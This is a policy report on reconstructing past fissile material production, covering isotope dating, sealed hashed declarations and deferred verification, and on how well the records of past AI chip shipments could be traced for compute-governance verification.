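Dating is most useful when a state presents an item and declares when it was last purified. Decay products left by incomplete purification can only make material look older, so a model age is an upper limit on the time since the last purification. If a state declares that a container of plutonium was last purified in 1960 and every clock gives 1985, incomplete purification in 1960 cannot explain the difference. The state's account is wrong or incomplete, unless the sample has lost decay products or picked up newer plutonium. If the clocks based on uranium decay products give 1957, a little leftover uranium might fully explain the difference.

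Dates can also help check accounting records. If a ledger lists the material in two containers as one batch, the two samples' model dates and isotopic compositions should match. This check works even if the dates are wrong, because two pieces of the same well-mixed metal should have the same error.

A cheat could easily make old metal look newer by purifying it. Making new plutonium look old would be much harder, because the cheat would have to add americium, neptunium and three uranium isotopes in the right proportions, and the metal would still contain too much plutonium-241 for its supposed age. Stanley notes that measuring several parent-daughter isotope pairs can reveal such tampering.

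Stanley describes a case in which dating supported other evidence about an item's origin. In 2003 a European laboratory in Karlsruhe received four seized uranium fuel pellets from Lithuania. Their dimensions and 2 percent enrichment suggested that they were for a Russian-designed reactor, and one of the possible types existed only at Lithuania's Ignalina plant. The impurities matched the Moscow manufacturer's specifications. The thorium age was about 12.6 years, which puts purification in late 1990 or early 1991. That falls between December 1989, when the manufacturer began making this fuel, and 1992, when a fuel assembly was stolen from Ignalina. The laboratory also tried the protactinium clock, but too little protactinium had formed. The date alone would not have identified the pellets, though a date in the 1970s would have ruled out this explanation.

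A nuclear-armed state would have to let inspectors take and dissolve a small piece of each item they wanted to date. It might refuse for weapon parts whose composition was secret. If the state has already used the material in tests or burned it in a reactor, inspectors can date only samples that someone set aside.

### A plutonium sample without a paper trail

Analysts can sometimes check the identity of an old sample without dating it. In September 1942, chemists working with Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium, produced the first plutonium compound large enough to weigh. It was 2.77 micrograms of plutonium oxide. A science museum in Berkeley, California, later displayed it for years, then asked the university's safety staff to remove it in 2007. The following year Phil Broughton, a university health physicist, recognised the significance of a small plastic box labelled "First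 sample of Pu weighed. 2.7 µg" in the hazardous material store. Without him, the sample might have been thrown out as radioactive waste (Norman, 2016, *Nuclear forensics using gamma-ray spectroscopy*).

The Smithsonian wanted proof of the box's contents before it would consider displaying them, but the documents tracing the sample's history had been lost. Norman, Thomas and Telhami (2014), in *Seaborg's Plutonium?*, left the box closed in case the sample was genuine. They placed it in front of a gamma-ray detector for 21 hours and found only the radiation expected from plutonium-239. From the signal's strength, they calculated that the box held 2.0 ± 0.3 micrograms of plutonium-239, while 2.77 micrograms of the oxide should contain 2.44 micrograms. They also saw a faint X-ray signal consistent with platinum, the material of the tray on which the 1942 chemists had left their sample.

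The most informative result was the absence of detectable americium-241. It meant that the sample had contained almost no plutonium-241, and so had probably not come from a reactor. Recent purification could not explain the result, because the detector could find as little as one americium atom for about every 4 million of plutonium-239, and ordinary weapon-grade plutonium would exceed that limit about eight hours after purification. Seaborg's group had made its plutonium by bombarding uranium with neutrons from a particle accelerator, a method that would leave very little plutonium-241.

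Norman and colleagues called their identification of the sample "not 100% conclusive". They had matched its isotopes and mass to the label but had not measured its age. By 2014, plutonium purified in 1942 should have produced about 4 nanograms of uranium-235, enough for a mass spectrometer to measure. To date the sample that way, they would have had to open the box and use up some of the plutonium.

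## Why early baseline declarations matter

Dates, waste samples and reactor graphite are most useful to inspectors who have a declared production history to test. The argument for writing that history early is that reconstructing past production takes records, former staff and plants together, that all of these are becoming scarcer, and that an error in the baseline carries over into every later balance. If these premises hold, a state should prepare its account while each kind of evidence can still expose mistakes in the others.

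### Why the evidence has to overlap

Suppose a state's reactor logs add up to 100 ± 5 tonnes of plutonium, while measurements of graphite from the same reactors give an estimate of 120 ± 4 tonnes. The standard error of the difference is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 tonnes, so a gap of 20 tonnes or more would arise by chance only about once in 500. Inspectors would know that something was wrong, but not what. Then a retired supervisor recalls that the operators kept a second series of logbooks in another building after an upgrade, and a search turns them up.

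If the supervisor had died before anyone asked, the gap might have stayed unexplained. If workers had already filled the reactor cores, nobody would have had reason to doubt the logs. The baseline would then have omitted 20 tonnes, enough for 5,000 weapons at 4 kilograms each.

Inspectors don't always need all three kinds of evidence to reconstruct production, since graphite alone can give a reactor's output to within a few percent. But graphite cannot show what happened to the plutonium afterwards. Podvig, Diakov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* that removals from a stock, unlike production, mostly leave no physical evidence that outsiders can examine. Waste is a partial exception, but for material that a state used up in weapon tests or naval fuel, inspectors would depend heavily on the records and the people who kept them.

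Soviet underground tests left significant amounts of plutonium and HEU at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan. The United States, Russia and Kazakhstan finished securing this material in 2012, but nobody has declared it to the IAEA, and according to Podvig and colleagues it apparently does not appear in any country's inventory.

The three kinds of evidence are available together only until the first is lost. Managers from the last years of American and Soviet production are around 80, so there may be only about a decade left to question them, however long the graphite lasts.

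Baseline errors also matter more as arsenals shrink. In the Trilateral Initiative, a joint project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA, the parties considered treating 1 percent of a state's inventory as a significant quantity. For Russia's 88 tonnes of weapons plutonium, that would be 880 kilograms. If the stock fell to 5 tonnes, the significant quantity would fall to 50 kilograms, but an 8-tonne error in the baseline would remain.

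### South Africa's head start

An early start helped inspectors verify South Africa's HEU production. They arrived only two years after production stopped, and in 1992 and 1993 they had thousands of pages of documents and could question the people who had run the plant. Even so, resolving an uncertainty of 526 kilograms of uranium-235 took several more years and a full remeasurement of the tails.

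Because inspectors started early in South Africa, they found the problem while they could still do something about it, though the country's account was not exact. If they began the same work on Soviet HEU in 2027, almost forty years would have passed since production ended.

### Preparing an account and publishing it

In 2009 the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) recommended that nuclear-armed states start preparing declarations immediately, even if they did not plan to share them. It argued that the surviving records were often inadequate and that the workers who could interpret them would become harder to find. The states had also kept their files without ever expecting outsiders to review their weapons programmes. The panel wanted the states to select and archive the data in a form that independent experts could check later.

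The panel did not expect this to remove all doubt. The world has produced enough fissile material for more than 100,000 warheads, and the panel thought that measurement errors, waste and weapon tests would make it impossible to account for as much as 99 percent of it. An unaccounted-for 1 percent would be enough for about 1,000 warheads.

Making a declaration can involve four separate acts, and a state can do some of them without the others.

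Preserving evidence means protecting logbooks, samples and plant parts from destruction, which a state can do without deciding what they show. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes this preservation as national preparatory work. But a well-kept archive can still contain unnoticed contradictions.

Compiling an account means combining the evidence into a material balance with margins of error. This reveals missing years and unlabelled units while staff can still help to explain them. The United States published an HEU figure in 1994 without compiling such a balance, and later had to raise it from 994 to 1,045 tonnes.

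**Committing to an account** means fixing one version of it so that any later change is visible. Keeping a report in a ministry safe is not enough, because officials could rewrite it without anyone outside knowing.

A state can publish an account while releasing very little information. NTI suggests that it could begin with three totals: its warheads, its HEU and its separated plutonium. In 1998 Britain declared its military material in little more than a sentence. Later releases could break the totals down by type of material, then by site, then by individual container. But publishing a total does not preserve the ledgers behind it, and a government might even feel freer to discard them once the total is public.

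The 2009 recommendation only requires governments to preserve and compile their records. This makes it easier for a secretive government to accept, but other states cannot tell whether anyone has followed it. They also cannot tell whether an account released in 2045 was written in 2026 or shortly before its release.

### Sealing an account with a hash

A government can prove when it wrote an account without showing anyone the contents. The simplest way would be to lock a copy in a safe under joint custody, but then the government would have to trust the other custodians and the lock. With a cryptographic hash, it can achieve much the same thing without handing over the document.

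A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file or find a second file with the same hash. If a state hands over the hash of a document in 2026 and the document itself in 2045, other states can run the function and check that the two match.

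Hashing a number by itself would not keep it secret. If a state hashed its plutonium total to the nearest kilogram, and everyone knew the total was below 200 tonnes, there would be only 200,000 possible values. A laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the match. The state therefore adds a random 256-bit number to the entry before hashing it, which creates about 10^77 possibilities, far too many to try. To open the entry later, the state reveals both the figure and the random number.

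In an appendix to Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Sébastien Philippe describes how inspectors could use such commitments. The state hashes its declaration so that it can open one part at a time. In one version, it seals a list of all its nuclear weapon sites and agrees not to move anything between them. Before an inspection, it opens the entry for one site, and inspectors compare it with what they find there. If negotiations collapse, the unopened entries stay secret.

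The sealed list also helps when another state suspects that a building contains undeclared warheads. The host can open just enough of the list to show that the location was on it from the start. If the building was not on the list, inspectors would need to visit it.

Philippe's examples mainly concern warheads and sites, but the same method could protect a production history, with one entry for each plant and year. A state might seal its figures in 2026 and let inspectors sample a reactor's graphite in 2040. It would open the entries for that reactor only after the laboratory had reported its result. Because the state could not have adjusted its figures to fit the measurement, this would be a blind test, like the one at Trawsfynydd. (The method would work equally well for a census of AI chips.)

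A hash shows only that a file has not changed, so if officials leave 5 tonnes out of the file, later checks of the hash will not reveal the omission. Philippe argues that the risk of exposure gives a state a reason to declare everything at the outset. That is plausible for a large site that satellites can see, but much less convincing for a few tonnes of metal in a tunnel, which a state would leave off the list.

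Sealing a declaration makes lying harder in one respect, because the state has to choose its false figures before it knows what evidence inspectors will have. For example, a state that falsified its figures in 2026 would have to guess which isotopes a laboratory could measure in 2040.

The state also has to keep the original documents, because nobody can recover a lost document from its 64-character hash. If the state loses the document or the random numbers, the commitment is worthless. A hash kept only in the state's own files doesn't prove anything about dates, so the state has to publish it or give it to other governments.

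Philippe suggests that a state could pad its list with dummy or duplicate entries to hide the number of weapons. In a production history, however, padding could let a state cheat by sealing two contradictory figures for the same reactor and year, then opening whichever was more convenient later. Requiring exactly one entry for each declared plant and year would prevent this.

### What states have declared by 2026

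The United States and Britain are still the only nuclear-armed states known to have published accounts of their military fissile material. The American accounts disclose discrepancies, including an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU. Britain's HEU account has a difference in the other direction, because its auditors found 21.86 tonnes and the records showed only 21.64.

Russia, the country with the largest uncertainty, has published nothing comparable. In September 1994 it agreed with the United States to exchange detailed data on their nuclear arsenals, but the exchange never happened. It would have come only about six years after the Soviet Union stopped making HEU for weapons.

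Civilian material is better documented. Since 1998, nine states, including the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, have followed voluntary guidelines that call for annual reports on their civilian plutonium. The latest reports cover 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). But as of March 2026, China had sent no figures for any year after 2016, and the United States had skipped its report for 2023. Only France, Germany and Britain also report their civilian highly enriched uranium (HEU).

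Less than 8 of the world's approximately 1,240 tonnes of HEU, or about 0.6 percent, is under international safeguards, based on figures the International Panel on Fissile Materials published in June 2026. States without nuclear weapons must report all their nuclear material to the IAEA, but their agreements bar the agency from publishing figures for individual countries.

The line between civilian and military stocks has also become less reliable. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and offered the material to industry. That October, Russia formally left an agreement on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. France has said it will make new warheads, as necessary, from material it released when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s. A baseline that covered only material in weapons programmes would miss stocks that a government could later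 move back into them.

Information about the weapons themselves is shrinking too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Its expiry ended the official declarations of deployed strategic forces that outside analysts had relied on, though it removed no production data because the treaty did not cover fissile material. Kristensen and Korda base their warhead estimates partly on how much fissile material each state has probably made, and without treaty data they may have to rely more heavily on those uncertain figures. They find that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less transparent. Britain, for example, announced in 2021 that it would no longer disclose the size of its warhead stockpile.

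The NPT's 2010 review conference encouraged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard reporting form as soon as possible. Members could have used the 2026 conference to press for better reporting. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that it ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third review conference in a row to do so. The conference president said a passage about Iran's nuclear programme was a very important reason for the impasse, and declarations were not the main obstacle.

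*The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026), a commentary for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology that persisted in November. A treaty requiring declarations therefore looks unlikely soon. That makes the 2009 advice more relevant, because a government can preserve evidence and compile an account without anyone else's agreement.

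### Reasons to wait

An early account may be wrong, and people may then defend it. Officials who signed a figure have a reason to resist changing it, and analysts who treat it as settled may interpret new evidence to fit. An analysis of reprocessing waste that started from a false declaration could make the same mistake.

When a state first opens its nuclear material to the IAEA, the agency expects discrepancies between the initial list and what it measures. A state could encourage corrections by giving margins of error from the start and keeping every later amendment with its date and reason. It could also hash each amendment.

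Trust would still affect how others reacted to a correction. The United States volunteered its 51-tonne correction, and outsiders could read the explanation. The same correction from a state already suspected of cheating might be taken as an admission of guilt. That risk is a good reason to compile an account thoroughly before committing to it, but not to delay the work, since fewer people and records would remain to reveal mistakes.

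Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A full declaration could show rivals where a country's nuclear sites are years before the country got anything in return. Totals can also reveal figures that governments treat as sensitive. If a state declared 10 tonnes of plutonium in 2,500 warheads, anyone could work out that the average warhead contained 4 kilograms. Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, might find it easier to declare fissile material than warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials suggests that such a state could put some of its material in a vague category like "other uses".

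Most of these worries concern publication, and sealing an account would avoid many of them. But even an account prepared in secret would be a security risk, because a single file summarising decades of production would be a much better target for spies than ledgers scattered across a dozen sites. Preparing it would also take a lot of work, since staff would have to find and compare records from every site.

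Waiting for better instruments helps a government only if the material to be measured survives. It has sometimes helped, as when later measurements of surviving American waste corrected figures that had been wrong from the start. But no future instrument will be able to analyse a diffusion barrier that workers have ground up and sealed in concrete, and nobody can question an accountant who has died. A state that expects better instruments therefore has more reason to save samples now. It can write its account from today's evidence and let future laboratories test it.

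### Deferred verification

The most developed alternative to checking everything at the start is what Podvig calls deferred verification. It deals with two problems: states will not let inspectors measure the material in active warheads, and nobody can reconstruct the whole history of a large programme exactly.

The state divides its nuclear complex into two segments. The closed segment contains its warheads, other material in active military use, and the plants that handle them. The state declares how much plutonium and HEU is inside, but inspectors cannot enter. The open segment contains everything else, including past and present production plants, waste and naval fuel. Inspectors can work there from the beginning, and the state can correct its figures as they learn more.

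No new material may enter the closed segment. Material may leave, but inspectors have to verify each removal. If the state declared C tonnes at the start and inspectors have verified removals of r₁, r₂ and so on, the amount left should be:

C − (r₁ + r₂ + …)

The final check comes when the state has emptied the closed segment or allows a full inventory of it. If the state declared 60 tonnes, removals and any remaining stock should add up to 60. The state can hide how much material its warheads contain by putting extra plutonium in the segment at the start and including it in the declared total.

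This method works around the secrecy problem. The host state should know the contents of the closed segment very accurately, and old production errors do not affect the sum. If it declared 60 tonnes but had 65 inside, it would have to smuggle 5 tonnes out or reveal them at the end. If it had only 55, it would come up 5 tonnes short.

It still depends on the baseline. Until the segment is empty, which could take decades, other states must rely on the host's declaration of what is inside and on inspectors to notice anything crossing the boundary. A state that had declared 60 tonnes but held 55 could secretly produce 5 more and add them to the segment, and its stock would then match its declaration. Podvig and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would have to design arrangements to keep new material out. That could be difficult around bases where warheads come and go for maintenance.

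The scheme is weakest against material the state leaves out of both segments. Suppose a state has made 100 tonnes of plutonium and used none of it. It declares 60 tonnes in the closed segment and 35 in the open one, and hides 5 in a tunnel. Over thirty years, inspectors weigh every batch that leaves the closed segment, find that the batches total 60 tonnes, and confirm that the segment is empty. They also find all 35 tonnes in the open segment. The inspections confirm every declared figure but do not reveal that the declaration is incomplete.

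To detect the missing 5 tonnes, inspectors would need evidence that the state had made 100 tonnes and not 95. They could not tell the difference if their production estimate were uncertain by 8 tonnes, but they almost certainly could if it were uncertain by only 1 tonne. Podvig expects that access to production, storage and disposal sites would gradually build confidence that nothing lies outside the declaration, but accepts that it may be technically impossible to verify the open segment accurately.

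Deferred verification lets a state postpone the inspection of its warheads, but not the reconstruction of its production history. If inspectors waited until the closed segment was empty before studying the old reactors and enrichment plants, they would start checking for hidden material several decades later, with even less evidence.

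## What evidence a past AI chip shipment leaves

An agreement to limit AI computing would probably limit AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies build for training and running large AI models. As with plutonium, inspectors could count a country's declared stock but might miss a hidden one, so they would need an independent figure for how many chips the country should have:

H = M + I − E − S

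H is the number of chips the country should still hold, M is the number it made, I is the number it imported, E is the number it exported, and S is the number it scrapped. For a country without advanced chip factories, M is zero and H depends mostly on I, which comes from the record of past shipments.

Export controls already create a need for records of past chip shipments. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, reports that the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and that smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of them. An investigator who finds a chip where it shouldn't be wants to trace its earlier sales, and one who finds that a chip is missing wants to trace where it went.

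In one respect, chips should be easier to account for than plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that a small number of companies dominate several key steps in making them, including design and fabrication. Those few companies therefore hold the early records, while records from after the first sale are spread among many holders.

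### One chip, from wafer to scrap

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints dozens of AI chips at a time on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It records how many wafers it processed for each customer and what share of the chips worked. Memory makers also keep order records, as do packaging plants, which join the processor to its memory. These records mostly concern batches, but the chip maker then gives each chip a serial number and a unique cryptographic key inside the hardware.

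Next the chip goes into a server, often with seven others, and from then on most of the paperwork describes servers. To connect a customs entry to a particular chip, an investigator needs the server builder's assembly record, which lists the chips in each server. Without it, the investigator might prove that 64 servers reached Malaysia, but not that this chip was one of the 512 inside them.

The table gives the usual position at each step. Practice varies between companies, and some invoices and delivery notes do list serial numbers.

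| Trace | Who holds it | What it identifies | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry output | Foundry, chip maker | Wafers and batches | No public figure |
| Memory and packaging orders | Suppliers, chip maker | Quantities | No public figure |
| Serial number and key | Chip maker | The chip | No public figure |
| Invoice | Seller and buyer | Usually a quantity | Five years for a sale under US export rules |
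| US export filing | Exporter, US agencies | A quantity and the parties | Five years for the exporter's copy |
| Customs entry | Importer, customs service | A quantity and a value | Depends on the country |
| Server assembly | Server builder | The chip and its server | No public figure |
| Delivery | Carrier, warehouse | Packages or servers | Five years for the exporter's shipping papers |
| Warranty and repair | Chip maker or server builder | The chip or its server | No public figure |
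| Resale and scrapping | Reseller, recycler | Often a quantity or a weight | Five years for a resale under US export rules, otherwise no public figure |

The five-year requirement comes from Part 762 of the US Export Administration Regulations. The five years have long been counted from the latest of several events, including the export, any re-export or diversion that the record-keeper knows of, and the end of the transaction. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) also requires at least five years, counted from the end of the calendar year of export. Singapore, a major trading hub for electronics, requires traders to keep supporting documents for five years too. Companies may keep files longer than these minimums, but none of the main makers or resellers appears to publish how long it keeps records that identify individual chips.

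Inventory logs, which show what a data centre has on site, are among the most useful documents. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the general American record-keeping requirement does not cover them. Only a group of pre-approved foreign data centres, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep such logs and report twice a year. For everyone else, the government has licence applications and export filings, which show what a customer has received over the years but not what it still has.

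Even a US export filing may not exist for a past shipment. Exporters submit this filing electronically before goods leave the United States, and three American agencies can consult it: the Census Bureau, Customs and Border Protection, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules. But most AI chips sold abroad are designed in the United States and made elsewhere. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia may never enter the United States, so the best official record of it would be in Taiwanese and Malaysian customs files.

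Repair records identify individual chips, but few chips need repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, only about 2 percent of chips would leave a replacement record in five years. Other data centres may run their chips harder and replace more of them, but repair records are still unlikely to cover most of a fleet.

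### Checking the total from the factory end

Records that give only quantities can still limit how many chips could exist. In an invented example, a foundry's books show 10,000 wafers for one chip model, with room for 60 chips on each. If 70 to 90 percent of the chips worked, the foundry made 420,000 to 540,000 working chips. Each finished chip needs five stacks of memory, and the memory makers delivered 2.5 million stacks, enough for at most 500,000 chips. The total is therefore between 420,000 and 500,000.

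If the chip maker's ledger lists 450,000 serial numbers, that total is consistent with the production estimate, but so is a true total of 480,000 with 30,000 chips missing from the ledger. To narrow the estimate, investigators would need the actual yield of each batch, which foundries treat as a trade secret. This is much like estimating HEU production from separative work, except that the chip companies are still in business and most of their staff have not retired.

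Following every chip through production would be hard even with full cooperation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees used to watch a production run at the factory, travel with the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and there are now millions of chips to follow.

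### Following a sample through its papers

Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips instead. An auditor picks chips at random and collects the papers for each, from manufacturer to exporter to recipient to final data centre. The check has two stages:

1. The auditor compares the export licence (or the exemption the exporter relied on) with the export filing, purchase order, invoice and the buyer's statement of intended use. The parties, quantities and destinations should all agree with what the licence allowed.
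2. The auditor then checks that the goods moved as declared, by comparing the licence application with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading that travelled with the shipment, and the receiving warehouse's reports and inventory logs.

BIS could do this itself and already has the legal authority, though it is unclear how systematically it uses that authority. The exporter's compliance staff could also do it. So could an independent auditor accredited by BIS, but no accreditation scheme exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

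The size of the sample determines how small a leak the auditor can expect to find. If a fraction d of all chips has gone astray and the auditor draws n at random, the chance of drawing at least one stray chip is:

1 − (1 − d)^n

If 1 percent of chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1 percent are missing, which is 1,000 chips out of a million, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95 percent.

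Even if an auditor draws a stray chip, its papers may look right. If half the stray chips have convincing forged documents, the 95 percent falls to 78 percent. An auditor can also only draw chips that are on the list, so if a maker or exporter left a shipment out of its books, no sample will include it, however large. Sampling can test whether records are correct but not whether they are complete, and dating plutonium has the same limit.

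Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip, mostly because chips are hard to follow after the first sale. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Others buy from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or through distributors. The few big distributors sell mainly through a large network of small resellers scattered across many countries. An American auditor has no general right to read those companies' books, and might need a formal agreement with each government before trying.

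Liability also gets harder to establish. A chip maker or server builder is generally not responsible for a later reseller's actions unless it knew that a diversion was planned. It can't avoid responsibility by deliberately ignoring warning signs in a transaction, because those signs create a duty to ask questions. American rules also bind foreign resellers when they handle these chips, but enforcing those rules abroad can require an indictment and extradition.

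Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose using document checks only to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. They rate the method's effectiveness as low and expect it to work alone only against people of low to moderate sophistication. That seems right for catching smugglers, who have every reason to forge papers, but the same documents would be more useful for reconstructing an ordinary year's trade, most of which is presumably honest.

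### What the chip itself can show

An inspector who has the chip can learn which chip it is and roughly when the factory made it. The serial number leads to the maker's production record, and markings on the package often include a date code. But labels can be forged. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that men connected with Super Micro had deceived inspectors about servers that were already in China. Switching the chip on and authenticating it with its built-in key is a much stronger check, but slower.

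None of this shows what happened to the chip after it left the factory, because a chip carries no record of its owners or the countries where it has been used. If an inspector finds one in a Shenzhen data centre and its serial number shows that the maker sold it to a firm in Singapore, the inspector has to rely on paperwork to trace how it got from Singapore to Shenzhen. A chip also contains nothing, like the americium in plutonium, that would show when somebody last handled it.

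A missing chip is harder to account for than missing nuclear material. Producing HEU or plutonium creates lasting waste, but a chip removed from a data centre leaves only an empty slot, which the operator can fill with another chip the same day. Shredding 1,000 chips leaves a heap of metal and plastic that could have come from 800 or 1,200. An owner who had illegally sold 200 chips could claim to have shredded them, just as a state could exaggerate its plutonium losses, but an inspector could not test the owner's claim by measuring the waste.

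### Power use and buildings

Large numbers of working chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues note that large-scale AI work often needs thousands of chips in one big data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and the grid operator knows how much power it draws.

A site's power use gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips it is running. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site could be running about 71,000 chips. If the chips are a newer model that needs 2 kilowatts each, the limit is 50,000. An analyst who did not know the model would be uncertain by more than 20,000 chips, and would also have to rule out that the site was doing something other than AI.

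Electricity use and satellite images are mainly evidence of present operation. Old electricity bills and archived satellite images can show that a data centre was running in 2024, which would help test a claim that it opened in 2026. They can't show whose chips were inside or how they got there. Chips stored in a warehouse draw no power, and a thousand diverted chips in use would need only 1.4 megawatts, which could easily go unnoticed in the consumption of an ordinary commercial data centre.

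### How many chips, and how many went astray

There is no public count of all the AI chips ever sold. Makers report revenue, so outsiders usually have to estimate the number of chips by dividing revenue by an assumed price. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from selling its less advanced chips in China. At illustrative average prices of $8,000 and $12,000, that would be 300,000 or 200,000 chips, respectively. Discounts, and sales of complete servers instead of bare chips, make the real calculation harder.

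Even a published number of units can be ambiguous. Nvidia's Blackwell processors combine two pieces of silicon in one package, and the company has sometimes counted each piece as a separate chip. If it reported shipping 6 million chips, that could mean 6 million packages or 3 million. Analysts often convert all models into equivalents of one well-known chip, which is a sensible way to measure computing power, but an inspector can't work out from that total alone how many objects to look for.

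Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but the American government has given no total.

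The estimates start from known cases. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding up the chips involved gives a minimum. Researchers at two American research groups, Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), have built statistical models to estimate the rest. These estimates are weak because they depend on the share of smuggling that nobody has detected, and there is no good way to measure that share directly. If the known cases involved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling were undetected and 1 million if 90 percent were.

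The resulting ranges are very wide. CNAS's model, published in 2025, produced a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. The figure of 450,000 for two years is consistent with that range, but it is an estimate rather than a count. Even the estimate of Soviet HEU production is much more precise, with an uncertainty of about 10%.

### Location checks and the law in December 2026

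Location checks could give future investigators better evidence. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server at a known place. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. A chip that replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, which excludes mainland China. A slow reply is less informative, because network traffic or an indirect route could also explain it.

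The calculation assumes that the reply comes from the chip itself and that nobody has tampered with the servers or the network. Avellar and Grunewald warn that determined opponents could defeat the check. They estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET's researchers compared the check with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips for the same money. They still recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

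Stored results from location checks would form a dated record of where each chip had been, which past shipments lack. But the record would begin only when an operator installed the chip, connected it and switched the checks on, so it would miss any chip that vanished between the factory and the data centre. A signal sent to a chip in 2026 also cannot show where that chip was in 2024.

As of December 5, 2026, no American law required makers or owners to track AI chips after export. American officials have, however, hidden location trackers in selected shipments that they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and BIS audits draw on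 its records. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30 it would make the tool compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, under a company policy that it could change.

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of checking compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it, with two other export bills, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act was likely to become law, but it had not yet done so.

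The industry has disagreed about whether it can comply with the tracking requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

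The committee's version does not require signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a passage that would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead, and objects that operators could move chips before an inspection they knew about. For anyone later reconstructing the chips' movements, a series of inventories with serial numbers would show where they were on certain dates, while regular signals would give a nearly continuous history if the law or the company required somebody to keep it.

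The same version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would cover chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Read literally, that excludes chips that are already abroad and do not change hands. Millions of chips could be in that position by the time the requirement took effect, and the evidence of how they got there would still be invoices, customs entries and resellers' files.

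## How quickly a reconstruction of past AI chip shipments would degrade

No published study has measured how fast the evidence of a past chip shipment disappears. A hypothetical example with stated assumptions can show which missing facts matter most, though it cannot replace a measurement.

### An illustration with 100,000 chips

Suppose manufacturers ship 100,000 AI chips in one year, with complete records for every chip. Some years later, an investigator tries to trace the chips using only the surviving records. A chip counts as traceable if those records identify its current owner or show that it was destroyed.

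How quickly the reconstruction degrades depends heavily on who bought the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. In the illustration, large cloud companies therefore own 70,000 chips and everyone else owns 30,000. The rates in the next table are all assumptions, because no public figures exist for them.

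| Assumption | Large cloud companies | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips resold each year without a usable record | 1% | 10% |
| Chips whose records vanish each year because a company closes | 0% | 3% |
| Chips scrapped each year without a record of their serial numbers | 1% | 2% |
| Remaining files that their holders discard after five years | 50% | 50% |

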